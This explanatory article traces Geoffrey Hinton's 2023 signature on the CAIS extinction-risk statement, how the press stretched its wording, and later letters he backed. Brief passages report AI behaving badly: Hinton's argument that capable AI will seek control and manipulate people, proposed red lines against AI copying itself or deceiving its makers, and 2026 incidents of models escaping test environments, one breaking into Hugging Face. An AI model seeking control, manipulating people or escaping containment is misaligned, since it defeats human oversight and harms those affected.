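# Geoffrey Hinton's signature on the 2023 Statement on AI Risk

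## What does the statement say, and how did Hinton come to sign it?

The Statement on AI Risk is a single 22-word sentence about the risk of human extinction from artificial intelligence. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a San Francisco nonprofit directed by the machine-learning researcher Dan Hendrycks, published it on 30 May 2023 and still hosts it. Roose (2023) reported in the New York Times article *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* that more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed it by that day. Geoffrey Hinton's name is first on the list.

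Hinton is a British-Canadian computer scientist and emeritus professor at the University of Toronto who spent his career on neural networks, computer models whose layered structure loosely imitates the brain. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, the best-known prize in computer science, with Yoshua Bengio, who also signed the statement, and Yann LeCun, who did not. He worked at Google for about a decade, until spring 2023. He won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 2024, more than a year after he signed.

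### The 22 words

The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* is one sentence: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside ..." Hinton signed only this sentence. The web page also has a short preamble, but the page labels the sentence separately as the statement.

Most of the words are looser than they look. "Mitigating" means reducing, so the statement is acceptable both to people who want AI development halted and to people who want it to continue with more safety research. "The risk of extinction" presupposes some risk, but that could be a chance of one in a hundred or one in two. "A global priority" leaves room for other priorities, and the statement doesn't specify who should do the work. "Alongside" puts AI in the same class as pandemics and nuclear war without ranking the three, so someone who thinks nuclear war is a much more likely catastrophe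 could sign in good faith.

The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) is headlined "Risk of Extinction from AI on Scale with Nuclear War". This goes a little further than the statement itself, because it compares the size of the two dangers, while the statement compares only the attention they deserve.

The statement gives no probability or date, doesn't explain how AI would kill everyone, and proposes no policy. *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'*, a report by the German broadcaster DW, pointed out that it left open both what the risks were and how severe the signatories thought them. The statement is consistent with different positions on whether AI development should continue, including those of two signatories. David Krueger, the AI researcher who initiated the statement, now wants a global shutdown of advanced AI development. *Rogue AI is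 already here* (Krueger, 2026) proposes achieving this by controlling or eliminating the advanced chips that AI runs on. Hinton wrote on Twitter on 5 May 2023, less than four weeks before the statement's release, that developers should continue because the possible benefits were so large, and should put "comparable resources" into safety. The two remarks are three years apart, and Krueger may have hardened his position in between.

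A person could not sincerely sign the statement if they put the chance of extinction at zero, or if they thought the chance was real but too remote to deserve a worldwide effort. Many AI researchers held one of those views in 2023.

Given what CAIS wanted from the statement, the names matter at least as much as the short text. CAIS writes in the preamble that people find it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks of advanced AI, and that the statement was meant to make this easier and to create "common knowledge" of how many experts share the concern. In game theory, common knowledge is something everybody knows, everybody knows that everybody knows, and so on. A researcher who privately worries about extinction may stay quiet for fear of being the only one, and a public list of names removes that fear in a way that private conversations cannot. The Center's launch post, *Statement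 on AI Extinction*, describes the aim in political terms, as moving extinction risk further into the "overton window", the range of ideas that people can discuss without seeming extreme.

### From Krueger's idea to the published list

Krueger was an assistant professor at the University of Cambridge when he proposed a single sentence in place of a longer letter. He had learned about deep learning, the technique behind modern AI, from Hinton's online lectures in 2012, then went to Montreal to study under Bengio. Krueger told a Canadian parliamentary committee that for most of his time in the field, human extinction was a taboo subject and researchers feared for their careers if they raised it. This is one participant's recollection, but it matches the obstacle the preamble describes.

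Hendrycks told Roose that the statement left out proposals because he wanted a text that could unite people who worry about powerful AI but disagree about which risks are serious and what to do. In his view, a menu of thirty interventions "dilutes the message". But the more people can agree to a sentence, the less it reveals about what any one of them believes. The pause letter, which the Future of Life Institute had published in March 2023, did include a proposal, a six-month halt to training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. According to Roose, it drew few signatures from the leading labs, but the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed the CAIS sentence.

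Hendrycks also called the release a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had voiced their fears only in private, but Hinton had already been voicing his in interviews for weeks by 30 May.

Roose reports that the organisers first showed the statement to a few high-profile experts, including Hinton, and that it then reached several of the major labs, where some employees signed it. Hinton's name may have helped bring the labs in, but Roose gives only the order in which people saw the text. He does not say when Hinton signed, whether Hinton suggested any changes, or whether anyone at a lab signed because Hinton had. He also does not describe Hinton as an author or organiser of the statement.

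The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) said in its release that it had verified signatories "through email confirmation or personal contact", without saying which method it used for whom. The public could sign too. By 2024, CAIS asked for a name, work email address, title and affiliation on its online form, and told people to expect a verification email and a small delay before their name appeared. The organisers published only the names of people above a certain standing, because they thought this would give the list more authority. The list was therefore selective from the start and shouldn't be taken for a poll of the field. Hinton's signature is almost certainly genuine, because CAIS named him first in its release and the New York Times reported his signature the same day.

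### Why his name stands first

Transcend's *Experts Urge Action to Mitigate ‘Risk of Extinction from AI’* (2023), an article from the day of the release, uses the phrase "lead signatory." The phrase is based only on Hinton's name being at the top of the page.

Hinton's signature was on the statement from the beginning, or very nearly. The Wayback Machine's archived copy of the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* from 31 May 2023 lists him first, followed by Bengio and three chief executives: Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The order is not alphabetical. It does not follow authorship either, since Krueger, who had the idea for the statement, is 53rd, and Hendrycks, whose organisation published it, is 134th.

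The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) probably put the most prominent names at the top of the list and grouped many of the rest by field or institution. Order of signing does not explain the list, because on a later and longer copy of the CAIS page, the congressman Ted Lieu and Bill Gates are seventh and eighth, places that other people held on 31 May 2023. Further down are a run of physicists, a run of philosophers, and five computer scientists from Toronto in a row.

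The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) does not appear to have explained the order of the names. The statement's page and the press release give no rule for it. CAIS's *Frequently Asked Questions* covers what the statement is, whether the signatories are verified, and how the statement came together, but not the order. One hint is that the press release describes Hinton and Bengio, the first two names on the list, as the two most cited computer scientists. If citations or fame decided the order, Hinton's first place reflects his standing in his field and would not show that he cared more about the statement, or did more for it, than other signatories.

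His entry gives his title as emeritus professor at Toronto and does not mention Google, which he had left by then.

### Leaving Google

Hinton had raised the possibility of extinction while he still worked at Google. In a CBS interview of 25 March 2023, which the post *Geoffrey Hinton—Full “not inconceivable” quote* (2023) transcribes, the interviewer asked him how likely AI was to wipe out humanity. He laughed, placed the chance somewhere between zero and 100 per cent, and then said it was "not inconceivable".

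His departure became public on 1 May, in an interview with the New York Times. Two days later he spoke at EmTech Digital, a US conference, where he set out the kind of mechanism that the statement omits. As Brown reports in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*, he argued that AI systems have no built-in drives like those evolution gave people, but that sooner or later someone will let them set their own subgoals. More control is a useful subgoal for almost any purpose, so a capable system will tend to seek it. If it is also much smarter than people, and has learned manipulation from everything they have written, it can get people to do whatever it cannot do directly.

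That same week he told Reuters that he was "in the camp that thinks this is an existential risk", and that it was close enough that people should be working very hard on it now (Daniel, 2023, *The ‘godfather of A.I.’ says his technology is a bigger threat*). This is a stronger claim than the CAIS sentence because it includes a judgement about how near the danger is. By the time the statement appeared on 30 May, anyone who had followed the news already knew that Hinton agreed with it.

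Reports from that month usually gave one reason for his departure. Roose wrote that he had quit so that he could speak more freely about the potential harms of AI. The Reuters story in Inquirer Technology, *AI pioneer says its threat to world may be ‘more urgent’* (2023), said he wanted to speak out without affecting his former employer. But in an interview with Zhao (2025), published on 30 December 2025 as *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover*, he said that he had always planned to retire at 75 and was leaving anyway. "I didn't leave Google just to speak freely", he told her, but he had timed his exit so that he could speak freely to the New York Times on 1 May.

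The two accounts differ less than they seem to. The word "just" leaves the wish to speak as part of the reason, and Brown's article on the conference already says that Hinton left "in part because of his age", so retirement was not an explanation added later. The story that he gave up his job to warn the world is wrong, because he had already planned to retire. But he did choose the date around an interview, which suggests that the warning mattered to him.

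### The pause letter

Two reasons are on record for why Hinton did not sign the Future of Life Institute's letter. The New York Times reported on 1 May that he had not wanted to criticise Google or other companies publicly until he had quit. He also thought a pause would not happen. He told Reuters that the idea was "utterly unrealistic", and Daniel reports that he told CNN that if the United States stopped developing AI, China would not.

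At EmTech Digital he was more careful. He said that stopping might be rational but that it was naive to expect it, because Google competes with Microsoft and the United States competes with China. He also mentioned the benefits in fields such as medicine, which make stopping harder. So he objected mostly that the letter was unlikely to succeed, and he did not say that the danger was too small to justify a halt.

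Neither reason applied to the CAIS statement, since Hinton no longer worked for Google and the statement contains no call for a pause. He could also sign it without having a remedy to offer, and according to Brown, he admitted at the conference that he had no simple one. This explains why he could sign one text and not the other, but not why he wanted to.

### His reasons for signing

Hinton is not known to have explained why he signed. The press release contains no quotation from him, and Roose reports only his reason for leaving Google. He comes closest in the interview with Zhao, where he describes what he had wanted to say in May 2023. He told her that people misusing AI was the more urgent problem, but that he had wanted to warn that AI smarter than humans might not need them and might take over, which the public did not seem to understand. He was answering a question about Google, and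 the statement did not come up.

In a conversation in June 2023, Hinton agreed with Andrew Ng, another well-known AI researcher, that the field needed a consensus like the one climate scientists have reached on climate change, Analytics India Magazine reported. A list of experts behind one sentence is an obvious step towards such a consensus, and Hinton may well have seen it that way when he signed. But he made the remark after the list was out, and he was talking about what researchers in general ought to do.

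## How did the press report his signature, and where did reports go beyond the text?

Reporters covering the statement on 30 May 2023 had its single sentence, a list of signatories and a press release to work from. Hinton does not seem to have given them a new comment. How prominently journalists featured him depended mostly on what they thought the story was about.

### Where Hinton appeared on the first day

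Roose presented the story as an admission by the industry, opening with leaders who feared the technology they were building. He named the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic next, and Hinton and Bengio in the following paragraph. Companies warning about their own product was news, but Hinton did not fit that story well because he had left Google that month. Engadget's *AI presents 'risk of extinction' on par with nuclear war* also named executives first. Fortune (2023) opened with Sam Altman and mentioned Hinton later, as a "former Google engineer".

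Writing for the Associated Press, Matt O'Brien named Altman and Hinton in the same sentence as the two best-known of the hundreds of signatories. Canadian outlets led with Hinton and Bengio, probably because both had made their careers in Canada. BetaKit's headline, *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio warn “risk of extinction from AI”*, names only those two, while the headline of Hemmadi's (2023) briefing for The Logic, *Hinton, Bengio, Altman sign letter warning of ‘risk of extinction’ from AI*, lists Altman third.

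Kenny Stancil, writing for the progressive news site Common Dreams, called Hinton "lead signatory" and gave him most of the early paragraphs. Altman appeared much further down, where Stancil wondered whether company insiders had signed to head off regulation. The executives' signatures, which had made the warning newsworthy for Roose, made Stancil suspicious of it.

Meyer (2023), in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers*, a Fortune newsletter, wrongly put Altman at the "top of the list". DW reported the same day that Hinton and Bengio were at the top, and Altman was fourth on the copy of the list archived the next day. Meyer may only have meant that Altman was the most prominent signatory.

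### How many people signed

Stancil counted 80 AI scientists and more than 200 other notable figures, or at least 281 people. Fortune reported "over 300", while Roose and Hemmadi reported more than 350. These figures are consistent because each is a minimum. Reporters probably also looked at the list at different times, and the Center for AI Safety kept it open to new names, so a count is hard to interpret without a date.

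The description of the signatories is a bigger problem than the number. Roose described all 350 as executives, researchers and engineers "working in A.I.", and BetaKit repeated this, crediting the New York Times, in an article that also names the musician Grimes as a signatory. The list included a former president of Estonia, the podcaster Sam Harris, the constitutional lawyer Laurence Tribe and the environmentalist Bill McKibben. The Center for AI Safety was open about this mix, and its release mentions philosophers, economists, physicists and climate scientists. By Stancil's figures, AI scientists made up less than a third of the list, although many of the others worked at technology companies. Citing "350 AI experts" alongside Hinton therefore overstates how many people shared his expertise.

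### "Alongside" becomes "on a par with"

The signatories asked for AI to be a priority "alongside" pandemics and nuclear war. Roose's first sentence described this as a warning that AI should be considered a risk "on a par with" them, and Engadget's headline applied "on par" to the risk of extinction itself. Both wordings go further than the statement, because two risks can be priorities without being equal. A hospital can prioritize both fire safety and infection control even though infections kill far more of its patients. Calling two risks equal requires comparing how likely they are, how much damage they would do, or both, and Hinton's signature doesn't commit him to any such comparison.

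Hemmadi also used "on par", but for the priority and not for the danger, which is much closer to the text. The Australian broadcaster ABC did better still. Vincent, in *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI*, has a headline that continues "should be a global priority like pandemics and nuclear war". (The article underneath is less restrained and has the creators of AI "screaming in unison".)

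The journalists who overstated the statement had some excuse, because CAIS's own headline did the same with the phrase "on Scale with Nuclear War". Meyer mentions the release, so at least some reporters had read it. Engadget's headline leaves out pandemics, as the release's does, though this could be a coincidence, since headlines have to be short. In the release, CAIS also credits the signatories with "establishing" extinction risk as one of the world's most important problems, though a list of names can only establish that many people hold a view, not that it is correct.

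Press reports similarly strengthened remarks Hinton made elsewhere. Hogg (2023) wrote in *Rogue AI will learn to 'manipulate people'*, a Fortune article of 10 October, that Hinton had told Reuters AI had become a bigger threat to humans than climate change. The headline on the Reuters story in May had been that the threat "may be 'more urgent'", and a threat can be more urgent because it is closer, without being bigger.

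### A call for regulation

The same article by Hogg contains the clearest misreport of what Hinton signed. Hogg wrote that in late May Hinton was at the top of a list of experts "calling for urgent regulation of AI", and then quoted the whole statement, which doesn't mention regulation or urgency. Meyer had correctly noted in Fortune in May that the statement had no policy prescriptions, and quoted Hendrycks telling Meyer's colleague Jeremy Kahn that he hoped it would inspire "additional thought on policies".

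The mistake came from the calls for regulation surrounding the statement's release. Altman had asked the US Senate for regulation earlier that month, and in the week before the release he and two other OpenAI executives had proposed an international safety body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. According to DW, CAIS timed the statement to coincide with a meeting in Sweden where American and European officials expected to discuss AI rules. BetaKit's first sentence links the warning to industry leaders' calls for regulation but doesn't equate the two. By October, Hogg was presenting such calls as the content of the statement.

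Hogg was right about Hinton's opinions. On 30 May, Hemmadi counted Hinton among the most prominent people who wanted AI "better managed or regulated". But Hogg wrongly attributed that opinion to the statement, and so made it look as if hundreds of other people had endorsed it too.

Hinton did call for oversight in a later open letter. Constantin (2026), in *‘We’re creating alien beings’*, describes the letter of 13 October 2026, in which Hinton, Bengio and hundreds of other scientists asked for an international body to set standards for containing AI models that can hack and to record containment failures. The 2023 statement does not propose any institution.

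### A call for a pause

Some readers could also have concluded that the signatories wanted AI development to stop. The website Brewminate republished Stancil's article with the claim, at the top, that more and more experts wanted a pause on advanced AI. Stancil does report calls for a pause, but they come from the pause letter, the American advocacy group Public Citizen and a group of doctors writing in a medical journal, not from the statement. Someone who read only the top of the page would probably have assumed that the "lead signatory" was one of the experts who wanted a pause.

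Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same* also blurred the difference by calling the pause letter "similar" and "slightly lengthier". O'Brien called it "much longer" and explained how the two texts differed. Leaders at OpenAI, Microsoft and Google had rejected a pause, but senior people at all three companies signed the statement. Meyer made the same point, writing that the new text "gets rid of that contentious pause business altogether".

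This confusion is easier to make now than in 2023 because Hinton has changed his position. *Godfather of AI joins calls to slow artificial intelligence* (Wood, 2026) reports that in September 2026 he backed a call by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to slow the development of more capable models. In May 2023 he had said that developers should carry on and put comparable resources into safety. His view in 2026 is not evidence of what he meant by signing in 2023.

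### An "extinction crisis"

Popular Science also wrote, in the line below its headline, that AI's leading minds had proclaimed that "we are facing an 'extinction crisis'". The inner quotation marks suggest that the signatories used this phrase, but it is not in the statement or in CAIS's release. "Crisis" implies something already happening, whereas the statement refers to a risk, which may never materialise. The article itself quotes the statement correctly. It is sceptical, with "hype" in its headline, and the exaggeration gave sceptics an easier target than the actual statement.

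Engadget made a different mistake when it described the statement as "effectively confirming" earlier fears about AI. The signatures confirmed that Hinton and others were worried, but the statement contains no argument or data to show that the worry was justified.

O'Brien's is the most reliable of the first-day reports. He quoted the statement in full, noted that it proposed no specific remedies, and asked some signatories what they meant. Hendrycks told him that "nobody is saying" that ChatGPT or GPT-4 was causing this kind of concern, and that the aim was to act before a catastrophe. Krueger said he was "not wedded to some particular kind of risk" and saw many ways for things to go badly. DW's report is about as good, although its headline mentions only executives. Meyer was right about what the statement left out, whatever he meant about Altman's place on the list.

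### What Hinton has said about the probability

The statement contains no probability, so Hinton's estimates have to come from his interviews. He has given several answers, and reporters have sometimes presented them as firmer than they were.

In the March 2023 CBS interview, the interviewer told Hinton he could laugh the question off. Hinton replied that it was "not inconceivable" and added, "That's all I'll say." Stancil quoted only "it's not inconceivable" and wrote that Hinton had "warned" this, which makes a refusal to give an estimate sound like a warning. Hinton also said that sensible people would try to develop AI so that it didn't wipe out humanity, and that he worried about a political system that needed everybody to be sensible.

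Hinton gave the range most often attributed to him, 10 to 20 per cent, in an interview on BBC Radio 4's Today programme in December 2024, a year and a half after he signed the statement. Constantin describes it as the chance that AI wipes out humanity in the coming decades.

On 9 September 2026 Hinton discussed the question again on the BBC's Newsnight. The presenter, Victoria Derbyshire, asked about an Anthropic researcher's estimate that AI had a greater than 10 per cent chance of killing everyone within a decade. Hinton answered that 10 per cent seemed "not an unreasonable estimate", but that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate". The News International's *Geoffrey Hinton’s AI warning* (2026) prints both remarks, but also says he told the BBC that the probability was "over" 10 per cent. That word came from the question, and the article presented the higher figure as Hinton's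 own estimate, although he had only accepted, with a strong reservation, the 10 per cent put to him.

He was more definite about timing. According to 凤凰网's *“AI教父”辛顿：AI灾难越来越近* (2026), a Chinese report on the same interview, he used to think a catastrophe was 30 to 50 years away, later 10 to 20, and now perhaps ten or less. Ten per cent looks like the bottom of his earlier range, but it covers a shorter period. If "the coming decades" means thirty years and the risk is the same every year, 10 to 20 per cent is roughly 0.35 to 0.75 per cent a year, while 10 per cent over ten years is about 1 per cent a year. By that measure he had become more worried. The calculation is only as reliable as the estimates, though, and Hinton himself doesn't put much weight on those.

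He made this plain a few days later on ABC Radio in Australia. According to Wood, he said that experts were estimating from instinct rather than evidence, that the honest range was well above 1 per cent and well below 99, and that nobody knew what figure to give. He was talking about AI escaping human control, which might not end in extinction, so the range shouldn't be read as an update to his earlier numbers.

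Later that month Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said on a New York Times podcast that the 10 to 20 per cent figure was "not grounded on science" and that all of Hinton's predictions had been wrong. The two men are closer on the first point than they sound, since Hinton had already said twice that month that nobody could estimate the risk properly, but they disagree about what follows from that. Hinton told the Guardian in October that he was pointing to a serious risk, not predicting anything specific, and that nobody would board a bus with a 10 per cent chance of crashing. The comparison depends on the chance being about 10 per cent, which it doesn't show, and it leaves out the benefits of AI, which Hinton had given in 2023 as a reason to continue.

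In the Channel 4 News article *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*, Kennedy (2026) asked Hinton whether AI could really exterminate mankind. Hinton, speaking in November 2026, gave no number but replied that there was "a significant chance of that". This is more pessimistic than anything in the statement, though he added that people could still do a lot to prevent it and that they weren't putting in nearly enough effort.

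## Who used his signature afterwards, and for what?

The Center for AI Safety, which had collected Hinton's signature, was the first organisation to use it. Its release of 30 May 2023 put "Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio" in the opening sentence, ahead of the heads of the AI companies. Hinton appears twice more in the release's list of notable signatories, once among three Turing Award winners and once, with Bengio, as one of the two most cited computer scientists. Most of the list consists of similar credentials, such as writing the standard textbook or building a famous system. The release doesn't mention that he had just left Google, a fact reporters repeatedly brought up.

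A Turing Award does not always indicate expertise in AI. Martin Hellman, the third Turing Award winner among the signatories, won his for cryptography, and the Center for AI Safety lists him on the statement's page under "Other Notable Figures", not under AI scientists. Hinton won his for neural networks, the technology that worried the signatories.

### How a famous name creates common knowledge

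CAIS wanted the list to create common knowledge that experts were worried, which private conversations can't do. Suppose ten researchers all fear extinction, but each will speak up only if she expects at least three of the others to do the same. Nobody speaks, and each takes the silence as a sign that she is alone. A survey that privately told each researcher about the other nine might not help, because she couldn't tell whether the others had seen the results and would act on them. But if four of the ten publish their names together in a newspaper, each of the four has the three others she needed, and so would any of the remaining six who joined.

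CAIS gathered hundreds of names before it published the list, so nobody had to go first. Hinton had been giving interviews about the danger all month and didn't need this protection, but he could provide it for others. Critics could no longer call a junior signatory a crank without saying the same of Hinton. His fame also brought newspaper coverage, which mattered because this protection depends on researchers knowing that their colleagues have seen the list too.

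It is hard to tell whether this worked. Krueger told the Canadian parliamentary committee that he had seen more researchers become concerned over time, and called 2023 a "watershed moment". But ChatGPT became famous in the same months, and it probably changed some minds independently of the signatures.

### Hassabis's retort

CAIS noted in its release that no leaders from Meta had signed. Meta's chief AI scientist at the time was Yann LeCun, the best-known sceptic about extinction risk.

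Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind later explained his own signature to Sebastian Mallaby, for Mallaby's book about DeepMind. Hassabis said he had thought for a long time before signing and would have liked an extra sentence about the benefits of AI. He signed because he wanted credible people to oppose the idea that there was no risk at all. If someone now said that LeCun saw no need for a safety debate, people could reply that "Hinton and Bengio and me and Dario" (Dario Amodei of Anthropic) and many other serious people thought the subject worth discussing. Hassabis thought the statement had done what its signatories wanted.

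Hassabis named Hinton first in this retort, and Hinton is also first on the list of signatories. He was an apt choice because LeCun's authority rested partly on the Turing Award he shared with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who were both on the other side. But Hassabis was defending the claim that the risk was "worth talking about", which is a much lower bar than the statement's "a global priority". He also gave this account well after the event, when he knew how the debate had gone.

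### Governments quoted the sentence and left out Hinton

Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, retweeted the statement and wrote that the government was "looking very carefully at this". According to STV News' *Sunak 'looking very carefully' at risk of extinction posed by AI*, he also told broadcasters that "reports" of an existential risk would concern people and that he wanted to reassure them. Sunak did not name Hinton, but STV's reporter did, quoting remarks Hinton had made at a conference "on Wednesday", which was 3 May, four weeks earlier.

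Through June, Sunak avoided endorsing the claim himself. In LBC's *Experts say AI could pose same risks as nuclear war and pandemics* (2023), he attributed the comparison to experts and said he hoped to avoid "scaremongering". He then opened London Tech Week alongside Hassabis, who advised the government on AI and is the signatory identified in The Independent's *Sunak steps up call for UK to lead on AI regulation*. When asked whether he believed in an existential risk, Sunak first mentioned jobs and misuse, then risks that "some would call existential".

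In the White House's *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre* (2023), the transcript for 31 May, a reporter asked about a statement from the "Center for Artificial Intelligence Security", signed by "dozen experts" (perhaps a slip for "dozens of"). John Kirby of the National Security Council replied that the administration took both the promise and the challenges of AI seriously, mentioned a meeting with technology executives, and ended with "yes, we're taking this extremely seriously". He did not repeat the word "extinction", and neither he nor the reporter mentioned Hinton. Jean-Pierre gave a similar answer, that the country had to mitigate the risks of AI before it could seize the opportunities. Neither answer amounts to an endorsement, because a spokesperson could say as much about almost any warning.

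Two leaders later read out the whole sentence in major speeches. In her *2023 State of the Union Address* to the European Parliament on 13 September, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen credited it to "hundreds of leading AI developers, academics and experts". Sunak credited it to "hundreds of the world's leading AI experts" in his *Prime Minister's speech on AI* on 26 October 2023. Neither named Hinton when introducing the quotation. Von der Leyen's description is better, though both leave out the musicians, lawyers and politicians on the list.

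Von der Leyen and Sunak drew opposite lessons from the statement. Von der Leyen used it to argue for "guardrails", by which she meant the EU's AI Act, and urged the Parliament to adopt the rules as soon as possible. Sunak said that Britain's answer was "not to rush to regulate", because a government could hardly write sensible laws for something it didn't yet understand. He announced an AI Safety Institute to test new models instead. Both could use the statement because it recommends no specific policy, as Hendrycks had wanted. It can't have prompted the AI Act, which the Commission had proposed in 2021.

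The two leaders did agree that there should be an international panel of AI experts, modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which summarises climate science for governments. This was close to the scientific consensus that Hinton and Andrew Ng had called for in June, though neither leader credited them.

Sunak added two things that are not in the statement. He introduced the quotation with a scenario in which humanity loses control of a superintelligent AI, which he called "the most unlikely but extreme" case. He also said that some experts thought this would never happen, and that nobody needed to lose sleep over it yet. He said he was acting anyway because "so many of the biggest developers of this technology" were themselves giving the warning. The head of a company still building the systems was more useful for that argument than a professor who had left Google, which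 may be why Sunak did not need Hinton's name.

### Campaigners and the Nobel Prize

Krueger told the Canadian committee that Hinton and Bengio were among the hundreds of researchers behind the statement. He named them to persuade the committee that fear of AI risk was respectable. He then made his own call for action, saying that the world was still not taking the steps needed to reduce the risk.

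The British campaign group ControlAI asks members of Parliament to support a text that begins by attributing the 2023 statement to Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and the chief executives of AI companies, then calls for binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems. The obvious Nobel Prize winners are Hinton and Hassabis, who received their prizes in physics and chemistry in 2024, after they had signed.

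This inaccuracy is small, because the Nobel committee honoured Hinton for work he had done decades earlier, and he knew as much about neural networks in May 2023 as he did after the prize. But a member of Parliament would naturally assume that the laureates already had the prize's prestige when they signed. The more serious problem is that ControlAI's demand for regulation, like Hogg's article, relies on the authority of people who signed a sentence that contained no such demand.

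### What Hinton has signed since

Hinton has since backed texts that, unlike the 2023 statement, make demands. He first did so in October 2023, when he and 23 other experts asked AI companies to spend a third of their research and development budgets on safety and ethical use, according to BetaKit's *Hinton, Bengio, among 24 expert signatories with policy-focused AI recommendations*. That would give safety half as much as everything else. His tweet of 5 May had called for "comparable resources", which sounds like more, so the joint letter may have been milder than his own position. In 2024 he endorsed a letter in which current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind asked the companies to be more open about risks, according to SiliconANGLE (2025).

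That September a group of scientists from China, the United States and several other countries proposed that each country set up an authority to register its AI systems. The authorities, coordinated by an international body, would agree on red lines, such as an AI copying itself or deceiving its makers. According to a news report republished by Portside, Hinton took part "remotely", so it is unclear whether he signed the proposal.

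The October 2025 statement went much further. Its signatories called for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", as FedScoop quotes it, meaning AI that outperforms people at virtually every cognitive task. Governments were to lift the ban only once there was broad scientific consensus that developers could build such systems safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in".

Stuart Russell, who had also signed in 2023, wrote that this was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a proposal to require adequate safety measures (The Daily Beast's *‘Godfathers of AI’ Warn Superintelligence Could Trigger Human Extinction*). That understates the proposal, because under its second condition even a system that every scientist considered safe would stay prohibited if the public didn't want it. Someone could sincerely sign the 2023 statement and reject this one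 because they think safety research is enough or that a ban would fail.

Hinton's signature is more surprising given who organised the statement. BetaKit's *Canadian AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton join global call* names the organiser as the Future of Life Institute, which had published the pause letter that Hinton did not sign. He had called a six-month pause unrealistic because of competition, which would make an indefinite prohibition even harder. He may have changed his mind, or he may have seen a difference between stopping work already under way and forbidding a kind of system that nobody had built. He may also have called for the prohibition without expecting it to happen.

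His co-signatories had changed as well, and now included Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, and the Duke and Duchess of Sussex. The Daily Beast also quotes warnings by Sam Altman and Elon Musk that accompanied the statement, and a hurried reader could mistake the two men for signatories. SiliconANGLE called it notable that two current employees of OpenAI and Anthropic had signed, whereas the heads of both companies had signed the 2023 statement.

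The letter of 13 October 2026 describes a narrower danger and a more specific remedy. It followed a series of incidents in which AI models escaped from test environments, beginning that summer when an OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Reuters' *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026), the signatories want developers at first to keep advanced models cut off from outside networks and under independent oversight. They also want the international body to apply its containment standards to the whole industry and eventually publish its register of serious incidents. Six large companies had made voluntary commitments at the White House a month earlier, but the signatories, who came from 34 countries, argued that such commitments were not enough.

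Hinton does not seem to have written this letter either. Nichols (2026) quotes David Lie, a professor at the University of Toronto, as saying "we drafted this letter" after talking to people who work on AI and on security, in *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*.

The 2026 letter, as Reuters and Nichols describe it, is about cyberattacks and damage to critical infrastructure, so these texts do not steadily escalate from the 2023 sentence. Someone who finds human extinction far-fetched could easily sign the letter. LeCun did not sign, and Reuters reports his view that the incidents were mainly engineering failures and not evidence of existential risk. He may be right, but containment standards are a normal response to engineering failures, so his argument hardly counts against the letter.

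### Washington, September 2026

A month before that letter, on 16 September, Hinton spoke at a private briefing for US senators from both parties. *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (Stan, 2026) lists the other speakers as Max Tegmark, who had also signed the 2023 statement, and Ajeya Cotra, who had investigated the Hugging Face hack. Hinton told reporters afterwards that Congress might have only a year left to impose safety measures.

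Ma (2026), in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, reports that Hinton wanted the government to have independent evaluators test AI models, and that senators had responded well to a comparison with the Food and Drug Administration, which checks that medicines are safe. He said regulation should work like a car's steering wheel, not its brakes. This is hard to reconcile with the prohibition he had signed eleven months earlier, or with his support that same month for slowing down. He may want brakes only for superintelligence, but Ma doesn't report him saying so.

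Reporters no longer needed the 2023 statement to explain who Hinton was. Ma introduces him by his Nobel Prize and his nickname. Fourlis (2026), in *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, a Greek report on the briefing, mentions the prize and his departure from Google. Common Dreams, where Stancil had called him "lead signatory" three years earlier, mentions the same two facts in *Sanders Sets Briefing on 'Extraordinary Dangers' Posed by Breakneck AI Development* (2026). The article's summary says he "quit Google so he could warn" of the risks, although by then Hinton had told Zhao he was going to retire anyway.

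His name was still used to support other people's warnings. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, reported on 10 September that leading figures had backed a warning by Paul Christiano of Anthropic. The photograph above the story is of Hinton. Nichols's article on the October letter links to the 2023 statement but doesn't otherwise mention it. The link is on the word "previous", where Nichols says that Hinton and Bengio have signed "many previous open letters".

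## What did critics say, and how were they answered?

Critics criticized both Hinton and the sentence he signed, and did not always distinguish between the two. Some of the harshest remarks about Hinton date from the first days of May 2023, after he had left Google but before the statement appeared, so they can't be about his signature. They are still relevant to how much weight it deserves.

### Authority in place of argument

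The economist Tyler Cowen objected to the use of Hinton's name. In a June 2023 post on the blog Marginal Revolution, *What does Geoffrey Hinton believe about AGI existential risk?*, he complained that people worried about AI relied on "single sentence statements, backed by signatures and arguments from authority". Hinton had signed the latest of these statements, so Cowen thought it worth checking what Hinton actually believed.

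Cowen read a New Statesman interview in which the reporter asked Hinton for the best argument against his own position. Hinton answered that LeCun thought his position was rubbish, and that everything depended on whether ChatGPT understands what it says. Hinton thinks it does. He also denied that people have an "inner theatre", a private stage in the mind where experiences appear. Cowen thought this denial was wrong and that it weakened Hinton's own case, since an AI with nothing like a human mind could still be very dangerous.

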